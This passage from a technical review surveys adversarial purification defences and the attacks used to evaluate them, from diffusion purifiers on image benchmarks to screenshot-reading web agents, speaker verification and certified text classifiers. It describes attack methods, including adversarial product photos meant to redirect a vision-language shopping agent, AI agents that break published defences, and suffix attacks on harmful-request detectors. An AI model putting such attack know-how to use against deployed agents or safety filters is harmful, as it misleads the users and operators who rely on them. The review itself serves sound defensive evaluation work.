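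The reverse process is also long. DiffPure runs its network about 100 times for each ImageNet image. To save memory, Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which gives the exact gradient of an ideal continuous process. But a computer takes steps of finite size, and the resulting errors can weaken the attack. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the adjoint method can overstate robust accuracy. BPDA needs less memory but approximates a diffusion model poorly.

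Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) offered a better approximation, which replaces the reverse process during the attack with one that takes fewer, longer steps. The attacker can differentiate through this shorter process exactly, then test the perturbation on the full defence. On CIFAR-10, their protocol uses 200 steps of PGD and averages each gradient over 20 draws. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy at 8/255 from the original 70.6% to 46.8%. Lin and colleagues' guided reconstructor later scored 14 points lower under this protocol than under AutoAttack.

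Lee and Kim also proposed a defence, which purifies the image eight times while gradually increasing the noise. Nguyen and colleagues compare it with earlier purifiers and with their own purifier, NADD. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 with a WideResNet-28-10. The last row shows the best adversarially trained classifier of that size in their comparison.

| Defence | BPDA | AutoAttack | PGD with averaged gradients |
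|---|---|---|---|
| Yoon and colleagues | 66.9% | 59.5% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 63.1% | 46.8% |
| Lee and Kim | 82.3% | 70.5% | 55.8% |
| NADD | 85.2% | 71.1% | 59.5% |
| Adversarial training | – | 63.4% | 66.0% |

(Lee and Kim's figure under BPDA is for one round of purification instead of eight.)

DiffPure's score varies by almost 35 points depending on the attack. The attack used also affects which kind of defence looks better. NADD scores eight points higher than adversarial training under AutoAttack but more than six points lower under PGD. An attacker can use whichever attack works better, so the fair comparison is between each defence's lower score, which is 59.5% for NADD and 63.4% for adversarial training.

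Later attacks, as Wang and colleagues describe them, changed other parts of the method. DiffAttack (2023) adds a loss computed from the intermediate images of the reverse process. DiffHammer (2024) replaces the plain average over noise draws with a loss based on expectation–maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between estimating hidden quantities and improving the fit to them. DiffBreak (2025) averages over draws but limits the perturbation using a learned measure of how different two images look. A single colour value can therefore change by more than the usual l-infinity budget, so DiffBreak's results are not directly comparable with the others.

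All these attacks require a lot of computation, and researchers often test them on only a few hundred images. Athalye and colleagues warn against treating this computation as protection. A defence that takes ten seconds to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

### NADD's record on ImageNet

Nguyen and colleagues report the highest ImageNet score in their comparison of purifiers and adversarially trained classifiers. Their defence was 44.23% accurate on 512 images attacked at 4/255 and 76.2% accurate on clean images. The previous best purifier, Lee and Kim's, had scored 42.15%. Some systems that add another defence have higher reported scores, such as 45.9% for Lin and colleagues' robust guide and 53.9% for DAD, though the attack used to test DAD had serious problems.

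NADD (noise-amplified diffusion defence) adds much more noise than DiffPure and keeps the image recognisable by pulling the reverse steps towards a target. The target is the input plus a random vector, whose length is between 0.75 and 1.0 in the experiments. The pull stops before the end of the process. Without this early stop, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to zero, because the model reconstructed the perturbation along with the image.

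The whole process takes at most 38 steps, so an attacker can compute the full gradient without approximation. Purifying an ImageNet image took 1.08 seconds, compared with 4.1 for DiffPure and 47 for Lee and Kim's defence.

NADD's record ImageNet score was measured under AutoAttack, and Nguyen and colleagues give no score under PGD with averaged gradients. On CIFAR-10, NADD scored almost 12 points lower under PGD than under AutoAttack, and a drop of three points on ImageNet would eliminate its lead. For two earlier purifiers, Nguyen and colleagues list AutoAttack results of 42.15% (Lee and Kim) and 38.71% (DiffPure), but Zhang and colleagues give the same figures as results of PGD with averaged gradients. Either one paper has the wrong label or NADD was tested against a weaker attack than the other two. With 512 images, the standard error is about two points, as large as the lead.

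NADD has a theorem that the reconstruction lands within a ring around the input, close enough to preserve the content but too far away to restore the perturbation. The ring's inner radius matters most for security, and the guarantee for it is very weak. For a 38-step process, the theorem covers an inner radius of at most about 0.005 and guarantees only a 0.5% chance that the reconstruction lands outside it. The experiments used an inner radius of 0.75. The ring also surrounds the input as received, which may already be an attacked image.

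Nguyen and colleagues write that extra noise is important in deceiving white-box attacks that rely on estimates from the diffusion model. Some of the measured robustness may therefore come from unreliable gradients. Nguyen and colleagues leave to future work attacks designed around the noise and the pull towards the target.

### One attack against many reconstructors

In July 2026, Wang and colleagues tested whether a system is protected when the attacker doesn't know which reconstructor it uses. They computed perturbations on one simple reconstructor, a diffusion model that adds noise and removes it in three steps, and applied them unchanged to eight others. Five of these use diffusion models, and the other three are a mean filter, a Gaussian filter with added noise, and JPEG compression.

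PGDTransfer is plain PGD with 40 steps and five noise draws per step. The tests used 500 ImageNet-style images, a budget of 4/255 and the same ordinary ResNet-50 behind every reconstructor. The table shows how often each attack caused a wrong label. The first row is PGD on the bare classifier, and the other attacks all use the simple diffusion reconstructor.

| Attack | Five diffusion reconstructors | Three simpler ones | All eight |
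|---|---|---|---|
| PGD on the classifier alone | 9.6% | 27.9% | 16.5% |
| BPDA | 33.4% | 71.2% | 47.6% |
| DiffBreak | 54.2% | 67.3% | 59.1% |
| DiffHammer | 55.2% | 79.3% | 64.3% |
| DiffAttack | 68.8% | 88.3% | 76.2% |
| PGDTransfer | 72.6% | 90.9% | 79.5% |

Wang and colleagues report an average success rate of 80.4% for the PGDTransfer attack, but this average includes attacks on the classifier without a reconstructor. Success rates against individual diffusion reconstructors ranged from 58.0% to 91.2%. With a perturbation limit of 8/255, every reconstructor failed on at least 97% of the images.

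Some of these errors may not be caused by the attack. Wang and colleagues say they used only images that every system labels correctly without an attack, but they list clean accuracies of 87.0% to 97.8% for the reconstructors. If the attack results cover the same images, up to 13 percentage points of the attack's success rate against the filters would be errors that occur even without an attack. For the diffusion reconstructors, it would be two to eight points, which is too little to change the conclusion.

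The attacker needs to compute perturbations through a reasonably strong reconstructor. Those computed through the mean filter fooled DiffPure only 7.4% of the time, compared with 63.6% for those computed through the diffusion model. A weak filter leaves in place many perturbations that a stronger reconstructor would remove. The diffusion model was also similar to some of the defences it was used to attack, since four of the five diffusion reconstructors began purification at the same point in the diffusion process.

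Of the ImageNet images that DiffPure labels correctly without an attack, it still labels about 54% correctly under the direct attack in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Under PGDTransfer, which never had access to DiffPure, it labels only about 38% correctly. The images and attack settings differ, but the result suggests that DiffPure's score of 38.7% on ImageNet is still too high.

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to reconstructors remaining sensitive in similar places. They add small random changes to an image and map, for each colour value, whether the output barely responds, always moves in one direction or varies with the change. An attacker can exploit the values that vary. The maps were positively correlated for every pair of reconstructors. However, agreement about the values that always move in one direction also raises the correlation, so two maps can look alike without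 sharing many exploitable places.

Perturbations transferred much less between adversarially trained classifiers. Wang and colleagues tested four with different architectures and found that perturbations computed on one fooled another 5.8% of the time on average at 4/255. The comparison with the reconstructors' 80% is imperfect, because direct attacks on these classifiers succeeded only 30% of the time, which left less to transfer. The classifiers also had no parts in common, whereas all the reconstructors protected the same ResNet-50, which the attacker had access to. At 16/255, transfer between the robust classifiers rose to 37.2%.

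These results weaken the case for any defence that depends on hiding its reconstructor. MagNet chooses an autoencoder at random, and Li, Yin and colleagues suggest having spare ones, but neither measure helps much if the same perturbation works against all the autoencoders.

The results are weaker evidence about a reconstructor in front of an adversarially trained classifier, because the ResNet-50 had no robustness of its own and a perturbation only had to survive reconstruction. A robust classifier should resist some of the perturbations that survive, but Wang and colleagues did not test how many. An attacker would probably compute the perturbation on a simple diffusion model together with a robust classifier. If the attacker had the defender's exact classifier and lacked only the reconstructor, the low transfer between classifiers would offer no protection. The attack would be harder if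 the attacker had neither.

The study also leaves out detectors, so its success rates include images that a detector might have rejected. Wang and colleagues expect a detector to behave like a separate two-class classifier, without the shared weaknesses they found in reconstructors.

### Attacks on detectors that use reconstruction error

Evidence from a related problem suggests that some detectors share weaknesses. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, attacked detectors meant to distinguish real photographs from images made by a diffusion model. Like MagNet's simplest detector, these reconstruct the image and measure how much it changes. This can reveal generated images because a diffusion model usually reproduces them more accurately than real ones.

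Jiang and colleagues tested three detection methods, each in four versions trained on images from different generators. DIRE uses a diffusion model to turn the image into noise and back, then compares the result with the original pixel by pixel. LaRE² measures errors in a compressed representation of the image, and AEROBLADE passes the image through an autoencoder. All 12 detectors worked well on unattacked images, but 100 steps of adaptive PGD at 8/255 reduced their accuracy to nearly zero.

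They then computed perturbations on one detector and applied them to another that used a different method and different training images. Average accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, because the detectors put nearly every image into one category and half the test images belonged to it. This helps a forger pass off a generated image as real only if that category is "real".

Neither of the usual defences helped much. Under attack, diffusion purification left accuracy near 50% in most cases. It also reduced accuracy on clean images, to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE, because it removed the small differences that the detectors measure. A hybrid defence may have a similar problem if its detector examines an image after reconstruction instead of before.

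Adversarial training failed completely for DIRE, whose robust accuracy was at most 3.4%. For LaRE² it reached 90.3% with one generator but only 23% to 39% with the other three. Jiang and colleagues compared the change that an attack causes in a detector's measurement with the size of the measurement itself:

ρ = ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖,

where φ(x) is the reconstruction error or a similar set of values. For DIRE, ρ was about 0.9, so the attack changed the measurement by almost its full size. It was smaller for LaRE², and smallest with the generator for which adversarial training worked best.

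These attackers only had to change the detector's output. Attacking a hybrid defence is harder because the perturbation must also make the classifier give a wrong label, and Matsumura and colleagues found that these two aims can conflict. Even so, the experiments show that an attacker can control the reconstruction error with small perturbations, so a detector's high accuracy against ordinary attacks is weak evidence of security.

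### Attacks by AI agents

Adaptive attacks take expert time, which is one reason many defences never face one from an independent team. *AutoAdvExBench*, by Carlini and colleagues, tests whether AI agents can carry out such attacks unaided. It contains 51 implementations of published defences in the researchers' original, often messy code. Another 24, from a teaching course, are much easier to read.

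The agent receives the code, a working version of the defence, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered images within the budget. A defence counts as broken if its accuracy on them is less than half of its clean accuracy. A classifier with 88% clean and 53% robust accuracy is therefore not broken, so even a perfect attacker might score below 100%.

In the 2025 conference version, Carlini and colleagues report that their strongest group of agents broke 37% of the real-world defences and 87% of the teaching examples. The language model Claude Opus 4 alone broke 30% and 79%. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke 75% of the teaching examples but only 13% of the real-world defences. Much stronger models have come out since, so current agents can probably break more.

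An earlier version of the benchmark recorded the stage at which agents failed. The best agent at the time produced a usable version of 31 of the 51 defences, made 22 of them differentiable, and succeeded with a one-step attack on 13 and then a PGD attack on 11. Of its 40 failures, 29 came before any attack began, often because the code was complicated or included steps with no derivative. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, so a defence that survives an agent may simply be hard to run.

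Still, adding an automated attack to an evaluation is cheap, as the first agents cost about $0.50 to $4 per defence in model fees. Based on successful AI-designed attacks on language models, *Claudini* (2026) argues that any new defence should at least withstand attacks of this kind.

### Checks for a hybrid defence

The following checks are based on Athalye and colleagues' advice and the failures above. Passing them does not prove that a defence is robust, but they would have exposed many of the inflated scores.

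1. **State the claim and finish the defence first.** Give the norm, the budget and what the attacker knows, and publish the code and trained weights. The attacker should know the reconstructor, the detection threshold and any voting rule, with only the random draws kept secret. If the designers change anything afterwards, they need to design a new attack.

2. **Attack the whole system.** Use the full gradient where memory allows and a shortened reverse process where it does not. BPDA with the identity function is a useful extra test, but it is too weak to be the main attack on a diffusion model.

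3. **Increase the steps and noise draws until accuracy stops falling.** A test with known, fixed draws, like the one that Liu and colleagues used, also helps to show how much of the robustness depends on unpredictable noise.

4. **Attack the detector and the classifier together.** The attack should lower the detection score while causing a wrong label. If flagged and unflagged images take different routes, the tester should attack each route. Correct labels, rejections and false alarms need separate figures.

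5. **Include attacks that do not use the system's gradients.** These include a gradient-free attack and perturbations transferred from the bare classifier, from another reconstructor, and from a version with simpler voting. CARSO's otherwise extensive checks lacked results of this kind.

6. **Look for signs of a broken attack.** Accuracy should fall steadily to zero as the budget grows. If random sampling finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack misses, the gradient attack needs more work.

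7. **Test each part alone.** Each part should face the strongest attack available against it, on the same images as the full system. A hybrid that scores below its own adversarially trained classifier has gained nothing from reconstruction, as happened with thermometer encoding.

8. **Count repeated attempts.** If a random defence labels an attacked image correctly 90% of the time, an attacker who can submit it ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. Some applications let an attacker retry and others do not, so the report should give results for both.

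## Tests beyond the standard image benchmarks

Nearly all the experiments described so far used small photographs with one label each. A system in everyday use may have to read text in a screenshot, recognise a voice or build a 3D scene, often quickly. Researchers have tried reconstruction in several such systems, but they have rarely attacked the resulting defences as hard as they attack image defences.

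### Agents that read web pages

Some AI agents choose what to click by passing screenshots of a page to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. Anyone who can put a picture on the page can therefore try to change the agent's choice. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested reconstruction for an agent built on an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. The agent had to pick a requested product from five on a shop page and, in a second task called TextVQA, answer questions about photographs that contain writing.

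Their main reconstructor is Divide-and-Conquer (DC), a diffusion purifier that adds extra noise to the parts of the image the model attends to most. The diffusion model works on 256-by-256-pixel images, and purifiers usually shrink the input to that size. On 250 TextVQA questions, shrinking lowered accuracy on clean images by 35.7 points because it destroys small lettering, which hardly matters for telling cats from dogs. Cutting each image into overlapping tiles and purifying them at full resolution lowered accuracy by only 4.0 points.

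The two figures come from different voting rules, which may exaggerate the gap. The shrunken version took the most common answer from eight noise draws and the tiled version from 20. With an average over four draws, the tiled version lost 10.8 points. The comparison on the shop pages is fairer because both versions combined four draws in the same way. There, the shrunken version lost 16.5 points and the tiled version lost 3.0. With an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, however, the tiled version still lost about 26 points on TextVQA.

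Each draw took 1.4 seconds for a TextVQA image, so 20 draws in a row would take 28 seconds. DC's original 200-step version took 64 seconds per draw and was no more accurate.

Lin and colleagues found that purifying only the product photos on a page reduced clean accuracy as much as purifying the whole page. Leaving the important parts of a page unpurified might preserve accuracy, but attacks also work best on those parts. Attacks that perturbed only the lettering succeeded on 64% of 50 TextVQA images, while attacks that perturbed an equal area elsewhere succeeded on 5% of 21.

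In the shop attacks, the attacker changes the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, eight times the usual budget. The change is visible, but people can still recognise the product. Some of these changes are also designed to survive the compression and rescaling that websites apply to uploaded pictures.

Methods that estimate the attack's strength from the input did badly here. SSNI sets the noise level for each input from the length of the diffusion model's score, which Yoon and colleagues used for detection. The agent chose correctly on 56.7% of 60 attacked pages with SSNI, compared with 75.0% with a fixed noise level that reduced accuracy on clean inputs by the same amount. The gap was almost as large on 273 other pages. SSNI's estimate barely separates smooth perturbations from ordinary picture content, rising by only about 1% on photos attacked this way. A detector that relies on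 the same score would probably miss these attacks too. SSNI did much better against faint perturbations of 8/255 on TextVQA, where it kept 84.7% accuracy, compared with 87.6% for DC.

The table shows results for the shop pages. The first attacker knows the agent's model and task but not the defence. The second also knows the defence and computes perturbations through it. The drop in performance on clean inputs was measured on 200 pages, and the other figures on 60.

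| Defence | Clean cost | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Random noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion, fixed noise level | 4.0 points | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC with more noise outside the attended parts | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG compression therefore protects mainly against attackers who don't expect it. The diffusion purifiers held up better, but their scores are upper estimates. When Lin and colleagues ran the attack on 20 pages with three times as many steps and a restart, the fixed-level purifier lost another 15 points and DC lost 2.5. They did not report this check for the strongest version in the table. At a budget of 128/255, DC still scored 30% on ten pages. The attacker can't alter the photo of the right product, so accuracy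 need not fall to zero, whereas for an ordinary classifier that score would suggest a broken attack.

### 3D scenes and attacks that waste computation

Some attackers try to exhaust a system's memory rather than make it give a wrong answer. 3D Gaussian splatting builds a scene from photographs by fitting many soft coloured blobs, called Gaussians, and adds more wherever the fit is poor. The Poison-splat attack gives the photographs a fine, noisy texture that takes many extra Gaussians to reproduce. In one indoor scene, it raised the number of Gaussians from 1.5 million to 7.4 million and peak memory from 11 to 48 gigabytes. A service that builds scenes from customers' photographs could run out of memory.

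*RemedyGS* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defends such services with a detector and a reconstructor. The detector is a small convolutional network that flags images with unnatural texture, and only those images go to the reconstructor. The reconstructor is an encoder-decoder that learns to turn attacked images back into the clean originals. Li and colleagues trained both on a million pairs of clean and attacked images from 320 scenes.

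Training the reconstructor on squared error alone left blurred patches, so Li and colleagues added a discriminator, the second network of a GAN, to push it towards more natural images. They call this "adversarial training", but unlike Mądry and colleagues, they train on attacked images without computing new attacks against the reconstructor as it learns.

Over the nine scenes of one benchmark, average peak memory was 12.1 gigabytes for clean photographs, 24.0 under attack and 10.6 with RemedyGS. Blurring every image saved even more memory but gave worse scenes. The detector was right on 94.0% to 99.4% of images across three benchmarks, so most clean images skip the reconstructor and clean scenes lose little quality. Quality did not drop in three of the four clean scenes that Li and colleagues list. In the fourth, a standard measure of fidelity fell from 35.5 to 34.5 decibels. Building a scene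 from the nine-scene benchmark took 25 minutes on average with clean photographs, 41 under attack and 25 with the defence. Li and colleagues do not give separate running times for the detector and reconstructor.

In the main tests, the attacker knew the scene-building software but not RemedyGS. Li and colleagues also ran what they call an adaptive attack on two scenes, and memory use stayed near normal. This is a weak test, because the attack keeps the altered photographs closer to the originals but never computes gradients through the detector or the reconstructor. A stronger attacker would look for textures that use a lot of memory but pass the detector, since those images reach the software unchanged. But many images would have to get through, since memory use in three scenes hardly changed when 10% of the attacked images skipped the reconstructor.

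### Speaker verification

A speaker verification system compares a similarity score with a threshold to decide whether two recordings come from the same person. Its equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where false acceptances and false rejections are equally common. In *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested defences on 4,000 pairs of recordings. A 50-step gradient attack raised a standard system's equal error rate from 1.25% to 69.35%.

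Bai and colleagues first tested AudioPure, which applies DiffPure's method to sound, with and without its denoising step. Adding noise and then removing it lowered the error rate under attack to 3.85%. Adding the noise without removing it gave 4.05% and took less than a tenth of the time. They concluded that the noise provides most of the robustness, and they built a defence that never denoises. A network predicts a helpful noise pattern for each recording, and the system adds a mix of this pattern and random noise to the recording. In training, a fixed verification system compares the altered recordings with the clean original, and the network learns to keep the similarity high for both clean and attacked inputs.

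The table gives equal error rates, where lower is better.

| Defence | Clean | Attacker unaware of defence | Attacker aware of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 2.95% | 3.80% | 41.60% |
| AudioPure | 2.90% | 3.85% | 10.40% |
| Predicted noise, one step | 1.75% | 4.45% | 11.15% |
| Predicted noise, two steps | 2.40% | 4.10% | 9.35% |

The last column weakens the conclusion about noise. Random noise and AudioPure did equally well against an attacker who did not know about the defence, but random noise did far worse against one who did. Denoising therefore seems to help against an informed attacker, although it may only make the gradients harder to follow.

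Predicted noise reduces performance on clean inputs less than any other method in the table, by half a point in the one-step version. Like LightPure on mobile devices, it needs only one pass through a network. Purifying and verifying ten seconds of speech takes about 0.14 seconds on a data-centre graphics card, compared with 0.5 seconds for AudioPure.

### Attackers who can only send queries

Online services usually keep their models private, so attackers are limited to black-box queries. A typical attack tries small changes to an input and keeps those that lower the score of the correct label. *PuriDefense* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2024) is designed to make comparisons between these scores unreliable. It uses a pool of small reconstructors that differ in architecture and in the attacks used to train them. The system cuts each input into patches and sends each patch to a randomly chosen reconstructor.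 Each patch goes through only one reconstructor, so a larger pool does not slow the defence. In tests with up to ten reconstructors, the running time stayed close to that of the classifier alone.

An attacker who wants to know how the score f changes in a direction u can send two queries and compute

( f(m₁(x + μu)) − f(m₂(x)) ) / μ,

where μ is a small step and m₁ and m₂ are the reconstructors that happened to process the two queries. If the switch from m₂ to m₁ alone changes the score by 0.01 and μ is 0.001, the estimate is off by 10. The attacker can average out such errors, but only by sending many more queries.

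Guo and colleagues use two theorems to support the claim that more varied reconstructors slow attacks down. The first gives an upper limit on the number of queries an attack needs to converge, and the second gives an upper limit on how often it misjudges a change. Both limits rise as the reconstructors become more varied. However, the actual number of queries and rate of mistakes could both be far below these limits, so neither theorem proves that variety slows attacks down.

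The experiments are better evidence. Guo and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with a budget of 8/255 and 2,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255. The table shows accuracy under Square Attack with 2,500 queries per image.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.9% | 76.5% | 5.2% |
| One fixed reconstructor | 86.3% | 2.1% | 67.7% | 5.1% |
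| Random noise | 77.1% | 60.5% | 64.7% | 60.1% |
| PuriDefense | 84.1% | 67.8% | 66.7% | 59.1% |
| Adversarial training | 85.5% | 67.3% | 57.5% | 46.8% |
| PuriDefense and adversarial training | 84.6% | 78.7% | 57.8% | 53.2% |

A single fixed reconstructor gave almost no protection, even though the attacker never had access to it, so most of PuriDefense's benefit comes from randomness. On ImageNet, plain random noise worked about as well as PuriDefense. Placing PuriDefense in front of an adversarially trained classifier raised its accuracy under attack by 11 points on CIFAR-10 and 6 on ImageNet. Most stacked defences gain less against white-box attacks, but the attacker here is much weaker, and the attack stopped after half as many queries as AutoAttack allows for Square Attack. An attacker could also compute perturbations on their own reconstructor and submit the finished images, as PGDTransfer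 does.

### Certificates for changed words

Randomised smoothing can also certify text classifiers. The size of a change is usually measured by the number of words that differ, because words have no natural equivalent of a small change in brightness. A certificate with radius 2 covers every text that differs from the original in at most two positions, whatever the new words are.

A certificate for changed words offers a different guarantee from a pixel certificate. A small change to the pixels doesn't change a picture's true label, but changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. If a classifier labels "the staff were helpful" as praise and has a certificate for one changed word, it must also label "the staff were useless" as praise. A paraphrase can keep the meaning but change nearly every word, which puts it outside any realistic certificate. Inserting a word near the start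 also shifts all the later words, so it counts as a large change when sentences are compared position by position.

In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) adapt denoised smoothing to text. A language model first shortens the input to its most informative words. The system then hides some of those words at random, fills the gaps with words of similar meaning and classifies the result. After many repetitions, it groups the filled-in texts by meaning, keeps the largest group and takes a majority vote.

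Suppose that the shortened text has n words, that s of them stay visible each time and that the attacker changes d. The probability that at least one changed word is visible is

Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s) / C(n, s),

where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. The certificate holds if the winning label leads every other label by more than 2γΔ in the vote, after an allowance for sampling error. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, describes how stable the filling-in step is, and 1 is the cautious choice. With 20 words, four of them visible, and a vote of 90% to 10%, the lead is 0.8. For one, two and three changed words, 2Δ is 0.40, 0.74 and 1.02, so the certificate covers two changed words.

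The formula works only if a hidden word doesn't affect the result. Wang and colleagues' formal definition meets this condition, because the filling-in step receives only the text with gaps. But they take synonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database, and looking up a synonym requires the original word, so an attacker who changes a word would also change its replacements. Grouping the texts causes another problem. It raises the certified radius by making the vote more one-sided, but the formula bounds the change in the vote over all the texts, not over the largest group, and an attack could change which texts are in that group.

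The certificate also applies only to the shortened text, not to the prompt the attacker writes. Changing one word of the prompt could lead the language model to keep different words, which might count as several changes to the shortened text.

In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) certify detectors of harmful requests by randomly replacing tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes. To find the worst case, they assume that the detector flags exactly those noisy texts whose probability the attack reduces most. This is the discrete version of Cohen and colleagues' flat boundary. With GPT-4o as the detector, the average certified radius was 2.02 tokens. When the attacker could change only a reserved space after the request, the average for Llama-3-8B was 6.41 tokens. Both are far below the 20-token suffixes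 that they use in their own attacks.

Vision-language models add the problem that their answers can differ in wording but mean the same thing. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) handles this with a classifier that compares answers, and its guarantee requires a known limit on that classifier's error rate. The paper also shows that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of samples is enough, with little loss. If the usual number is 100,000, the model still has to generate between 100 and 1,000 answers for each input. As in denoised smoothing, a denoiser could clean the noisy images before they reach the model without invalidating the guarantee. But a radius measured in pixels would not cover changes to the wording of the prompt.
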